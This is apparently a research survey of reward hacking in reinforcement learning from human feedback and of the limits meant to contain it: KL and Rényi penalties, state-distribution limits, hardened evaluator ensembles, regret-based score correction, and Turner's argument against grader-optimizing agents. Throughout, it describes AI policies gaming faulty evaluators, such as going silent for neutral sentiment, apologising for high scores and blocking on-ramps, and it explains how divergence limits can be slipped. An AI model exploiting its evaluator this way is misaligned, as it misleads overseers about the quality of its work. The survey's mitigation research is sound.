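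The theorem also leaves out power laws, whose tails are heavier than exp(−t^θ) for every θ. A simpler argument covers many of them. The gain in score is the base policy's average of (w − 1) · (score − mean). Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product by the sizes of its two factors, gives

E_π[score] − E_π₀[score] ≤ σ · √χ² = σ · √( e^(D₂) − 1 ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the score under the base policy. This requires only that the variance is finite. In the power-law example, with tail t^(−3), σ is 0.87. A limit of 0.15 nats at order 2 allows a gain of at most 0.35 points, while the first cheating policy in the table gained 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. The bound also shrinks to zero when the divergence does.

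For other orders α, a divergence limit works if the average of |score|^(α/(α−1)) is finite. For a tail t^(−a), this holds when α is above a/(a − 1). If α is below that value, the construction that defeats a KL limit also defeats this one, and the divergence it needs goes to zero as the cheating becomes more extreme. For t^(−3) the boundary is 1.5, so order 1.25 fails and order 2 succeeds. For t^(−1.5), which has infinite variance, the order must be above 3. A developer who doesn't know how heavy the tail is therefore has a reason to choose a high order.

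Zhang and colleagues' theorem bounds the evaluator's score but not the true reward. If the true reward has finite variance, the order-2 inequality also applies to it, and the true reward can fall by at most its standard deviation times √χ². When the chatbot goes from 1% apologies to 10%, χ² is 0.82 and the standard deviation of its true reward is 0.0995, so the true reward can fall by at most 0.09, which is the amount it does fall. An order-2 limit therefore caps the damage but can't ensure that optimization helps.

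### Experiments with Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 1,500 steps against an evaluator with 0.5 billion parameters. A stronger reward model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. They evaluated the policy every 10 steps on 128 held-out prompts.

The original evaluator's scores looked light-tailed, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising each score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The ranking of answers stays the same, but extreme scores count for far more. The researchers compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, all at β = 1.

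With a KL penalty and scores raised to any power above 1, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the evaluator's score generally kept climbing. With a Rényi penalty of order 2 to 10, the gold reward rose and then levelled off. The Rényi results were similar when the researchers added heavy-tailed random noise to the scores instead of raising them to a power.

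The fixed β makes these results harder to interpret. For the same policy, a Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the same β penalizes the policy more at higher orders. Raising scores to the eighth power also makes them much larger, which weakens any penalty with a fixed β. A KL penalty with a higher β might also have prevented the collapse, but the experiment doesn't test this. The gold reward is also a score from another model.

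A second experiment attacked the evaluator to produce the extreme scores. A policy of 1.7 billion parameters wrote answers of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers passed the raw token numbers to Skywork-Reward-V2, an evaluator built on a Llama model with a different vocabulary. The evaluator therefore scored nonsense, without seeing the prompt. The experiment trained on 5,000 prompts with eight answers each and compared KL with orders 2 and 4.

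Under the KL penalty, the evaluator's scores developed a heavier upper tail, and the gold reward rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, the evaluator's score and the gold reward rose together and then levelled off. Order 4 reduced the upper tail the most. But the gold model was a small reward model that scored the decoded nonsense, also without the prompt. It couldn't judge whether the text answered the question, so a rising gold reward isn't evidence of better answers. The experiment suggests that higher orders limit the search for extreme scores.

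### Limits on the states visited

To guarantee an improvement in the true reward, a theorem needs some assumption about the evaluator. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the score and the true reward have a correlation r above zero on the base policy's behaviour. They prove that

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · ( (gain in score)/σ_score − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

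If the score and the true reward are both measured in standard deviations, the score equals r times the true reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with it. By the same inequality as before, the remainder can add at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) to the score, so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

Suppose r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, so the remainder can contribute at most 0.44 standard deviations. If the score rises by 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least 0.4. If the score rises by only 0.3, the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. With r = 0.5, even a rise of 0.8 isn't enough. For the apologising chatbot, r is −1 because its only high-scoring answers are its worst ones, so the theorem doesn't apply. Measuring r requires the true reward only for ordinary behaviour, which people are best able to judge.

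Laidlaw and colleagues measure χ² over the states an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes. Limits on actions alone can miss a slow drift. If a base policy raises or lowers some quantity by one unit at each step with equal probability, and an optimized policy raises it 55% of the time, the two policies differ by only 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, though, the optimized policy has raised the quantity by 100 on average, about three times the standard deviation of 32 under the base policy. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an optimized policy gave slightly smaller insulin doses than the base policy, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

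They tested the limits on five tasks where an unrestricted optimizer did badly. In the traffic task, the evaluator rewarded average speed, while the true reward was for short commutes. The optimized cars blocked motorway on-ramps to keep the main road flowing. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
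|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Limiting the states recovered 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the insulin task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. In the tomato task, it did better than training on the true reward. The two kinds of limit are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because its answer doesn't influence which prompt it sees. In that setting, χ² beat KL by 0.13, less than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

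These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward, which a developer usually can't see. The state limit is also harder to apply because the divergence over states can't be calculated directly. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a discriminator to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated the divergence from its output. This gives the optimizer another learned model to train against, although the discriminator is retrained continually.

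A developer can also limit how far ahead an agent is rewarded for planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes training in which outcomes beyond a short horizon never affect the agent's updates, so training doesn't favour long schemes for inflating the score. It reports that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) combined this with approval feedback and avoided multi-step reward hacking, including on a programming task.

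### Staying where the evaluator has data

Dai and colleagues limit the policy to behaviour that appears in the evaluator's training data, however far that behaviour is from the base policy. They use a model of that data to predict each next token, and they count a token as supported if the model gives it a probability above zero. During reinforcement learning, supported tokens keep their usual estimated value, and unsupported tokens get the lowest value possible. They prove that training then steadily improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

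A test of whether support tracks the evaluator's accuracy compared answers written during training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. The evaluator agreed with a gold model on 75.91% of pairs of supported answers, but on only 58.10% of pairs of unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%.

The limit therefore removes the answers on which the evaluator does little better than chance. But the evaluator still misjudges about a quarter of the supported pairs, and the limit doesn't prevent the policy from concentrating on those mistakes. The proof of improvement applies only to the evaluator's score. For example, if apologies appear in the training data and the evaluator overrates them, the chatbot can apologise in every answer.

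Working one token at a time creates two further problems. Language models almost never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so the method needs a cutoff. A long answer can also be extremely unusual even if every token in it is supported. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 1%, the whole answer has a probability of 10^(−200).

### When the base policy only imitates people

Most limits measure distance from a base policy that learned to imitate people, and such a model sometimes does things that no person would do. If people never take some action and the model takes it once in 1,000 times, the model is still an excellent imitator, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats measured from people to the model. But a policy identical to the model has an infinite KL divergence measured from the policy to people.

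Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem can be severe in new situations. They consider an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how people behave, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that imitates people well can be extended with an instruction to maximise the score after some event that has never happened. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the extended program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Past data cannot separate the two programs because they have made identical predictions so far.

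When the event happens, the imitator assigns the score-maximising behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). The optimizer can therefore adopt that behaviour for a one-off penalty of at most 0.69 × Δ nats, however long it continues. Δ is smallest when the event and the score are both simple to describe. Collecting more data barely helps, because the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complex only extremely slowly. Raising the Rényi order doesn't help either, because the optimizer makes no sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as likely as it is under the imitator.

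Nobody can build this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text. Mixtral served as the base policy and also played a student, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The agent's reward was a small sentiment model's score of how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

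The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Once both sides were silent, the base policy predicted more silence, so the agents used most of their KL budget at the start and very little afterwards. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

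A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base policy does in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one in 22,000 of the real conversations used for training. They conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the base policy.

When they made conversations longer but kept the budget the same, silence was about as frequent as before at a budget of 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the average divergence per token had fallen. They therefore advise developers to track the total divergence.

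The experiment is a weak test of the theorem. The sentiment reward was poor to begin with, and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its high score. The researchers also discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had learned too little. The experiment does show that a seemingly tight budget can allow a large change in behaviour.

The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 10%, 5% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. It uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. With high probability, an agent that stays within a KL budget of this imitator also stays within the same budget of the people being imitated. But no one knows how to approximate this imitator with a large language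 model, and the agent sometimes has to wait for help.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL limit is better than a limit on total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A total variation limit of 1% would let the policy move 1% of its probability to whatever scores highest, even if the base policy would never do it. Any finite KL limit would prevent this.

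### What a limit gives up

A limit on how far a policy can move from the base policy restricts rare good outputs and rare bad ones equally. If the base policy finds a correct proof once in a billion attempts, a policy that always gives that proof diverges from the base policy by 20.7 nats, as does one that always gives an equally rare exploit. Cohen and colleagues accept that preventing radically inhuman behaviour could also limit how far an agent surpasses people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that weaker optimization is unlikely to add enough safety to justify the lost capability, because limiting optimization restricts planning and action in general.

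The strength of this objection depends on what the limits are compared with. Laidlaw and colleagues' limits gave better results on all five tasks than unrestricted optimization, which is the realistic alternative. They gave worse results than training on the true reward on three of the tasks, especially the pandemic one. A developer who wants results that the base policy almost never produces would lose more from such limits.

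Some recent methods leave out the KL penalty. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that staying close to a reference policy can suppress valuable improvement. Their method instead assumes that the evaluator's scores for each prompt could be wrong by up to δ in total. It minimises the worst-case regret, which is the most the policy could lose compared with the best policy for the corrected scores. In practice, this adds a reward bonus for high-scoring answers the policy rarely gives. With a small δ, the policy still favours the top-scoring answer, while a very large δ makes it spread its answers evenly.

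Gold reward peaked at 1.43 during training with this method, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Finding those peaks required the gold reward, so the figures are what each method could achieve with perfect stopping. The method still uses KL divergence to measure how far the policy has drifted, and adjusts δ during training based on it.

That experiment used learned scores for human preferences, where over-optimization is most likely. Lambert separates this kind of training from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answer, as it can for many mathematics problems. A limit is less necessary when the checker is accurate and the agent can't alter it, because a high score then usually means a correct answer.

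## Combining a hardened evaluator with a limited optimizer

Hardening makes an evaluator's error grow more slowly as outputs become less familiar. A KL limit restricts how many unfamiliar outputs the optimizer can produce. Under suitable assumptions, the worst possible damage is proportional to the product of the error's growth rate and the amount of unfamiliar output, so progress on one method makes the other more useful.

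### A bound that uses both

If the outputs of the base policy and the optimized policy are treated as two piles of sand of equal weight, the Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance the grains must travel to turn the first pile into the second. If the error has a global Lipschitz constant L, moving a grain a distance r changes its error by at most L·r, so the average error changes by at most L·W.

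KL divergence doesn't measure distance, so a KL budget limits W only if the base distribution thins out quickly. Call the base distribution Gaussian-like with scale σ if, for every function f with Lipschitz constant 1 and every number λ, the average of exp(λ·(f − its mean)) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2). Roughly, no smooth measurement of the outputs has heavier tails than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Bobkov and Götze proved in 1999 that this holds exactly when every policy at a divergence of K nats satisfies W ≤ σ√(2K). *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) gives the theorem and its proof. Together, the two steps give

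change in average error ≤ L · σ · √(2K).

The inequality used earlier for light tails leads to the same result. It limits a policy's average score to at most βK + β·log Z for every β. If the score is replaced by the error minus its base average, log Z is at most L²σ²/(2β²), so the change in average error is at most βK + L²σ²/(2β). This bound is smallest at β = Lσ/√(2K), where the two terms are equal and sum to Lσ√(2K).

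| Largest change in average error, σ = 1 | K = 2 nats | K = 50 | K = 200 | K = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| L = 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Reducing L by a factor of 10 allows a budget 100 times larger for the same bound. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If the base distribution is normal and the error rises linearly with slope L, a policy that shifts every output by 10 standard deviations uses 50 nats and reaches the limit of 10 exactly.

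The joint bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions for a normal distribution with spread σ in every direction. With 150,528 dimensions and σ = 1, two random draws are typically about 549 units apart, so the distance bound would allow errors in the hundreds. The joint bound allows a change of 2 at 2 nats.

However, L limits the slope of the error, while hardening reduces only the slope of the evaluator. If the evaluator and the true reward both have slopes of up to 1, the error can have a slope of up to 2. Hardening that cuts the evaluator's slope to 0.1 lowers the limit on the error's slope only to 1.1, which allows an optimization budget 3.3 times as large. Cutting L tenfold requires an evaluator that is accurate as well as smooth, with a score that rises and falls with the true reward almost everywhere.

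With such an evaluator, the bound can certify an improvement. Suppose L = 0.1, σ = 1 and K = 2, so the average error can change by at most 0.2. If the average score rises by 1.5, the average true reward must rise by at least 1.3. Establishing that L is 0.1 is difficult because it requires knowing the true reward of unfamiliar outputs.

### One measure without the other

Without a budget, smoothness doesn't limit the damage. With L = 0.1 and σ = 1, a policy that moves every output 1,000 units in the worst direction raises the average error by 100. The move uses 500,000 nats, but an optimizer without a budget can still make it. A limit on text length does cap the error, but the cap can be too high to help. For example, it is 61 points for an evaluator that changes by 0.03 per token.

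Without smoothness, a KL budget can also fail, even if the base distribution is normal. Suppose a single number x describes each output, x is normal with standard deviation 1, and the error is exp(x²/6). The error is 1 at x = 0, 1.2 at x = 1 and 4.5 at x = 3, but about 400 at x = 6. The outputs are light-tailed, but the errors have a tail close to t^(−3), the power law for which 0.15 nats was enough to raise the average score by 15 points. No KL budget above zero therefore limits the average error.

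If the error is bounded, a budget works without any smoothness. *Convergence rate and concentration inequalities for Gibbs sampling in high dimension* (2014) restates a version of the theorem in which any two different outputs count as 1 unit apart. Every base distribution is then Gaussian-like with σ = 1/2. If the error's largest and smallest values differ by B, the average can change by at most

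B · √(K/2).

For the apologising chatbot, B is 2. Apologising half the time uses 1.6 nats, so the formula allows a change of up to 1.8, and the actual change is 0.98. Above 2 nats, the formula's limit exceeds B and adds nothing. A bounded score with a very tight budget therefore protects an unhardened evaluator, but the protection disappears quickly as the budget grows.

### Where the assumptions fail

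The bound requires the slope limit to hold wherever the optimizer can go, not just near familiar outputs. For example, the error exp(x²/6) has a slope below 0.4 within one standard deviation of the centre, where 68% of the outputs lie. It would look safe in tests on ordinary outputs, even though its slope grows without limit farther out.

Some methods enforce a different kind of smoothness. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalizes steep gradients in the training loss, and explains that this makes the loss change slowly when the network's weights change. This may be useful in training, but L measures how much the score changes when the output being scored changes, and a network that is smooth with respect to its weights can still be steep with respect to its inputs.

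The bound also fails if the true reward jumps, as it does when one wrong character makes a program crash, because a smooth evaluator can't match the jump. If the score and the true reward both run from 0 to 1, the error runs from −1 to 1, and the bounded version of the theorem still applies up to 2 nats. For such tasks, the guarantee comes entirely from the budget.

The base distribution can itself have heavy tails. Suppose an evaluator overrates answers by only 0.01 points per word, and the share of answers longer than w words is (100/w)^3. The probability that the error exceeds t points is then t^(−3). At 0.15 nats, a policy can raise the average error by about 15 points by making one answer in 100 longer than 100,000 words. Limiting answers to 2,000 words prevents this, because the error then runs from 1 to 20 and 0.15 nats can change its average by at most 5.2 points.

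Even when σ is finite, it may be large for text. Suppose answers are 2,048 tokens long, distance is the number of differing tokens, and the error changes by at most 0.03 per token. If the tokens were independent, σ would be about 23, and 2 nats could change the average error by at most 1.4 points. But a chatbot's first few words influence everything that follows. In the extreme case, where the base policy picks between two texts that share no tokens, σ is 1,024 and the limit at 2 nats is 61 points, no better than smoothness alone guarantees. Real chatbots fall somewhere between these cases, and a developer would have to find out where before relying on the bound.

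### Experiments that vary both

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) comes closest to testing every combination of the two measures. It follows the design of Gao and colleagues with open models. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote the answers, and most evaluators had 44 million parameters. In the harder condition, the researchers gave a quarter of the comparisons the wrong label to imitate disagreement among human raters.

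They hardened the evaluator by training five copies on the same data from different random starts. One rule gave each answer the lowest of its five scores. Another used the average minus a multiple of the variance, so an answer lost points when the copies disagreed. With noisy labels, PPO training gave the following results.

| | No KL penalty | Penalty of 0.01 | Penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
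| One evaluator | over-optimization | over-optimization | none, but a significant loss of gold reward |
| Five evaluators, either cautious rule | less over-optimization | none, with no notable loss | gold reward as high as with one evaluator, or higher |

The hardened evaluator needed a penalty one-twentieth as large, which fits the idea that hardening allows a looser limit. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, or about 8.4 nats, the cautious rules for combining the five scores showed no over-optimization, even without a separate penalty. Averaging the scores still led to over-optimization when the labels were noisy.

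Five copies trained on the same data also learn the same wrong labels, and the cautious rules can't detect an error that all five share. The researchers chose each method's best penalty using the gold reward. Most comparisons across penalties used a single random seed, though the main ones used three.

In a newer study, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) combine hardening with a different kind of limit. They trained an evaluator to compress each answer into a short internal code that keeps what predicts people's preferences and discards the rest. The codes of reward-hacked answers lay far from those of the starting model's answers, so they penalize that distance, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. They also count the share of answers so far out that a normal distribution would produce them less than 1% of the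 time, and propose stopping training when that share climbs.

The paper describes hardening and limits as complementary. With GPT-4 as judge, the hardened evaluator beat a standard one, and adding the limit improved the results further. The limit depends on the hardened evaluator's code, so it can't be added to the standard evaluator in the same form, and the comparison doesn't show what the limit would achieve alone. The limit would also let through a bad answer whose code looks ordinary.

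None of these experiments sets L or K to fixed values, so none tests the formula. One could test it directly by training evaluators with several enforced Lipschitz constants, optimizing against each at several fixed budgets, and having people judge the outputs. Halving the error's Lipschitz constant should allow about four times the budget before the error reaches the same size. Image generators would suit this test because many start from random noise that is exactly normal, so σ is known if the optimizer acts on that noise. The evaluators would need similar accuracy on ordinary images, since otherwise a smoother evaluator might do worse because it had learned less.

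### Correcting the score instead

Wang and colleagues, whose method minimises worst-case regret, object to relying on a KL limit because the policy still maximises the same faulty score, only over a smaller set of policies. They call the limit a "last-resort hedge" and prefer to correct the score.

To see how the correction works, imagine an opponent who can change the scores of the possible answers to one prompt by up to δ points in total, after seeing the policy. The opponent increases the policy's regret most by adding all δ points to a single answer, the one with the largest value of

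score − δ × probability of giving it.

To account for high-scoring answers that it rarely gives, the policy assigns some probability to close competitors. With three answers scoring 1, 0.8 and 0 and δ = 1, it gives the first 60% of the time, the second 40% and the third never. Without the correction, it would always give the first.

The correction handles small errors among answers with similar scores better than a single large error in one answer's favour. Suppose the chatbot has 99 different ordinary answers that score 0 and one apology that scores 1. For any δ below 99, the optimal policy still apologises every time. At 99, it spreads its answers almost evenly and apologises 2% of the time. The practical algorithm smooths this rule and applies it to 16 sampled answers at a time, so its behaviour would change more gradually, but correcting an error that gives one answer a clear lead still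 takes a large δ.

Wang and colleagues justify letting δ grow with the policy's KL divergence by using an inequality from the same family as the joint bound. This inequality limits the average size of the error by the divergence plus a term that depends only on the base policy. The divergence therefore sets how much error the method allows for in the score but doesn't restrict the policy. The researchers switched off the KL penalty in every run. The table gives each method's highest gold reward and the divergence at which it occurred, averaged over five seeds.

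| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, with δ growing | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO, no correction | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO, no correction | 1.20 | 27 |
| Five evaluators, average minus variance | 1.00 | 36 |
| Limit to supported tokens (after Dai and colleagues) | 0.96 | 42 |
| Five evaluators, plain average | 0.94 | 33 |
| Penalty from a compressed code | 0.87 | 45 |
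| Worst-case score instead of regret | 0.79 | 33 |

Here the ensembles did worse than a single evaluator, the opposite of the 2023 result. All of the evaluators were trained on the gold model's labels, so the difference may be because the five ensemble members started from small language networks, while the single evaluator started from an existing reward model of about 184 million parameters. The penalty from a compressed code is also a simplified version of Miao and colleagues' method, since the main score still came from an ordinary evaluator.

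Planning for the worst possible score performed badly because it doesn't account for which answers the evaluator ranks highest and penalizes any concentration of probability. Wang and colleagues prove that when the evaluator ranks answers correctly, the regret version does at least as well. The benefit of either correction depends on the evaluator's quality. When the evaluator agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, compared with 85.7% in the main test, the methods performed similarly.

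The experiment doesn't show that limits are unnecessary. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods can deteriorate after drifting too far from the initial policy, so a developer would still have to limit optimization by stopping at some point. They cite two large training efforts that succeeded without a KL penalty, but at least one used rule-based rewards, which leave less room for error than a learned evaluator. They also didn't test combining their correction with a KL budget.

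### Four positions

Researchers who agree that learned evaluators have faults still disagree about what to do.

| Position | What it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening needs limits | A smooth error everywhere, and a budget small enough to match | Measuring the error's slope on unfamiliar outputs |
| Limits are enough | A trustworthy base policy that already produces good outputs fairly often | Limits exclude rare good outputs along with rare exploits |
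| Retraining the evaluator is enough | Labellers who recognise every fault that matters | New attackers still beat KataGo after nine rounds |
| Agents shouldn't search for high scores | A way to train agents that pursue the goal itself | Strong planning may involve such a search anyway |

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) made an early case for planning around faulty evaluators. It gave subjective estimates of a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they would do so afterwards and 35% that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The essay notes that evaluators still give high scores to gibberish even when developers retrain them during training, so such training needs a KL penalty. It favours alignment methods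 that tolerate faults in their components, such as methods that direct optimization away from inputs likely to fool the evaluator.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to building agents that aim to find the plan a grader rates highest, because such an agent is always looking for ways to fool the grader, and a more capable agent finds more of them. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other cares only about doing what she would judge to be hard work. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he learns where her judgment goes wrong and exploits it.

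On this view, a simpler goal doesn't help, because an agent could also fool a grader that scores plans for planting flowers. Turner doesn't expect a grader that improves alongside the agent to keep up either, since the agent designs its proposals to get past it. He doubts that a quantilizer would fix the design, because someone would still have to find a base distribution and a threshold that yield mostly good plans. He doesn't object to using a grader during training, as long as the trained agent ends up pursuing the goal rather than a high grade.

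His argument is partly statistical. Suppose an agent picks the best-rated of several equally good plans, and the ratings have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winner is overrated by 0.85 on average with 3 plans and by 4.9 with a million. The agent's choice diverges from a random pick by 0.43 nats in the first case and 12.8 in the second. With Lσ = 1, the joint bound limits the average overrating to 0.93 and 5.1, respectively. An agent that considers only a few sensible plans therefore keeps its divergence small, even if nobody has set a limit on it.

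The main reply is that any strong planner may search for overrated plans, whatever its designers intended. A typical planning agent uses one network to propose actions, another to predict their results and a third to estimate how good those results are. It searches many possible plans and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the third network overrates some strange plan, a wide enough search will tend to find it, even if the agent has no goal of exploiting the error.

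Turner's defenders answer that a capable agent also chooses how to plan. If it learned to make diamonds, training strengthened thoughts that led to diamonds, such as studying geology, but not the thought of looking for flaws in its own idea of a diamond. The flaws exist, but the agent has no particular reason to look for them, just as people rarely search every conceivable plan for the one that would most impress them.

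Critics think this reasoning relies too much on the training environment. A new environment might make imitation diamonds easy to produce for the first time, and if the agent's concept of a diamond includes them, making them will look like an ordinary way to get diamonds. Critics also worry that training could preserve a habit of trying odd plans. Each time the value network overrates such a plan, the agent gets reinforcement until people correct the network, and the habit may survive the correction. Defenders expect the habit to fade because it earns no net reinforcement, while honest methods keep earning it.

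Researchers could address part of this dispute by training a planning agent, planting a fault in its value network that only an unusual plan would trigger, and then increasing the amount of search. If the agent finds the fault more often as it searches more widely, the critics are right about that design. If it keeps to the kinds of plan that worked in training, its habits are acting as a limit, and researchers could measure how much divergence that limit allows.
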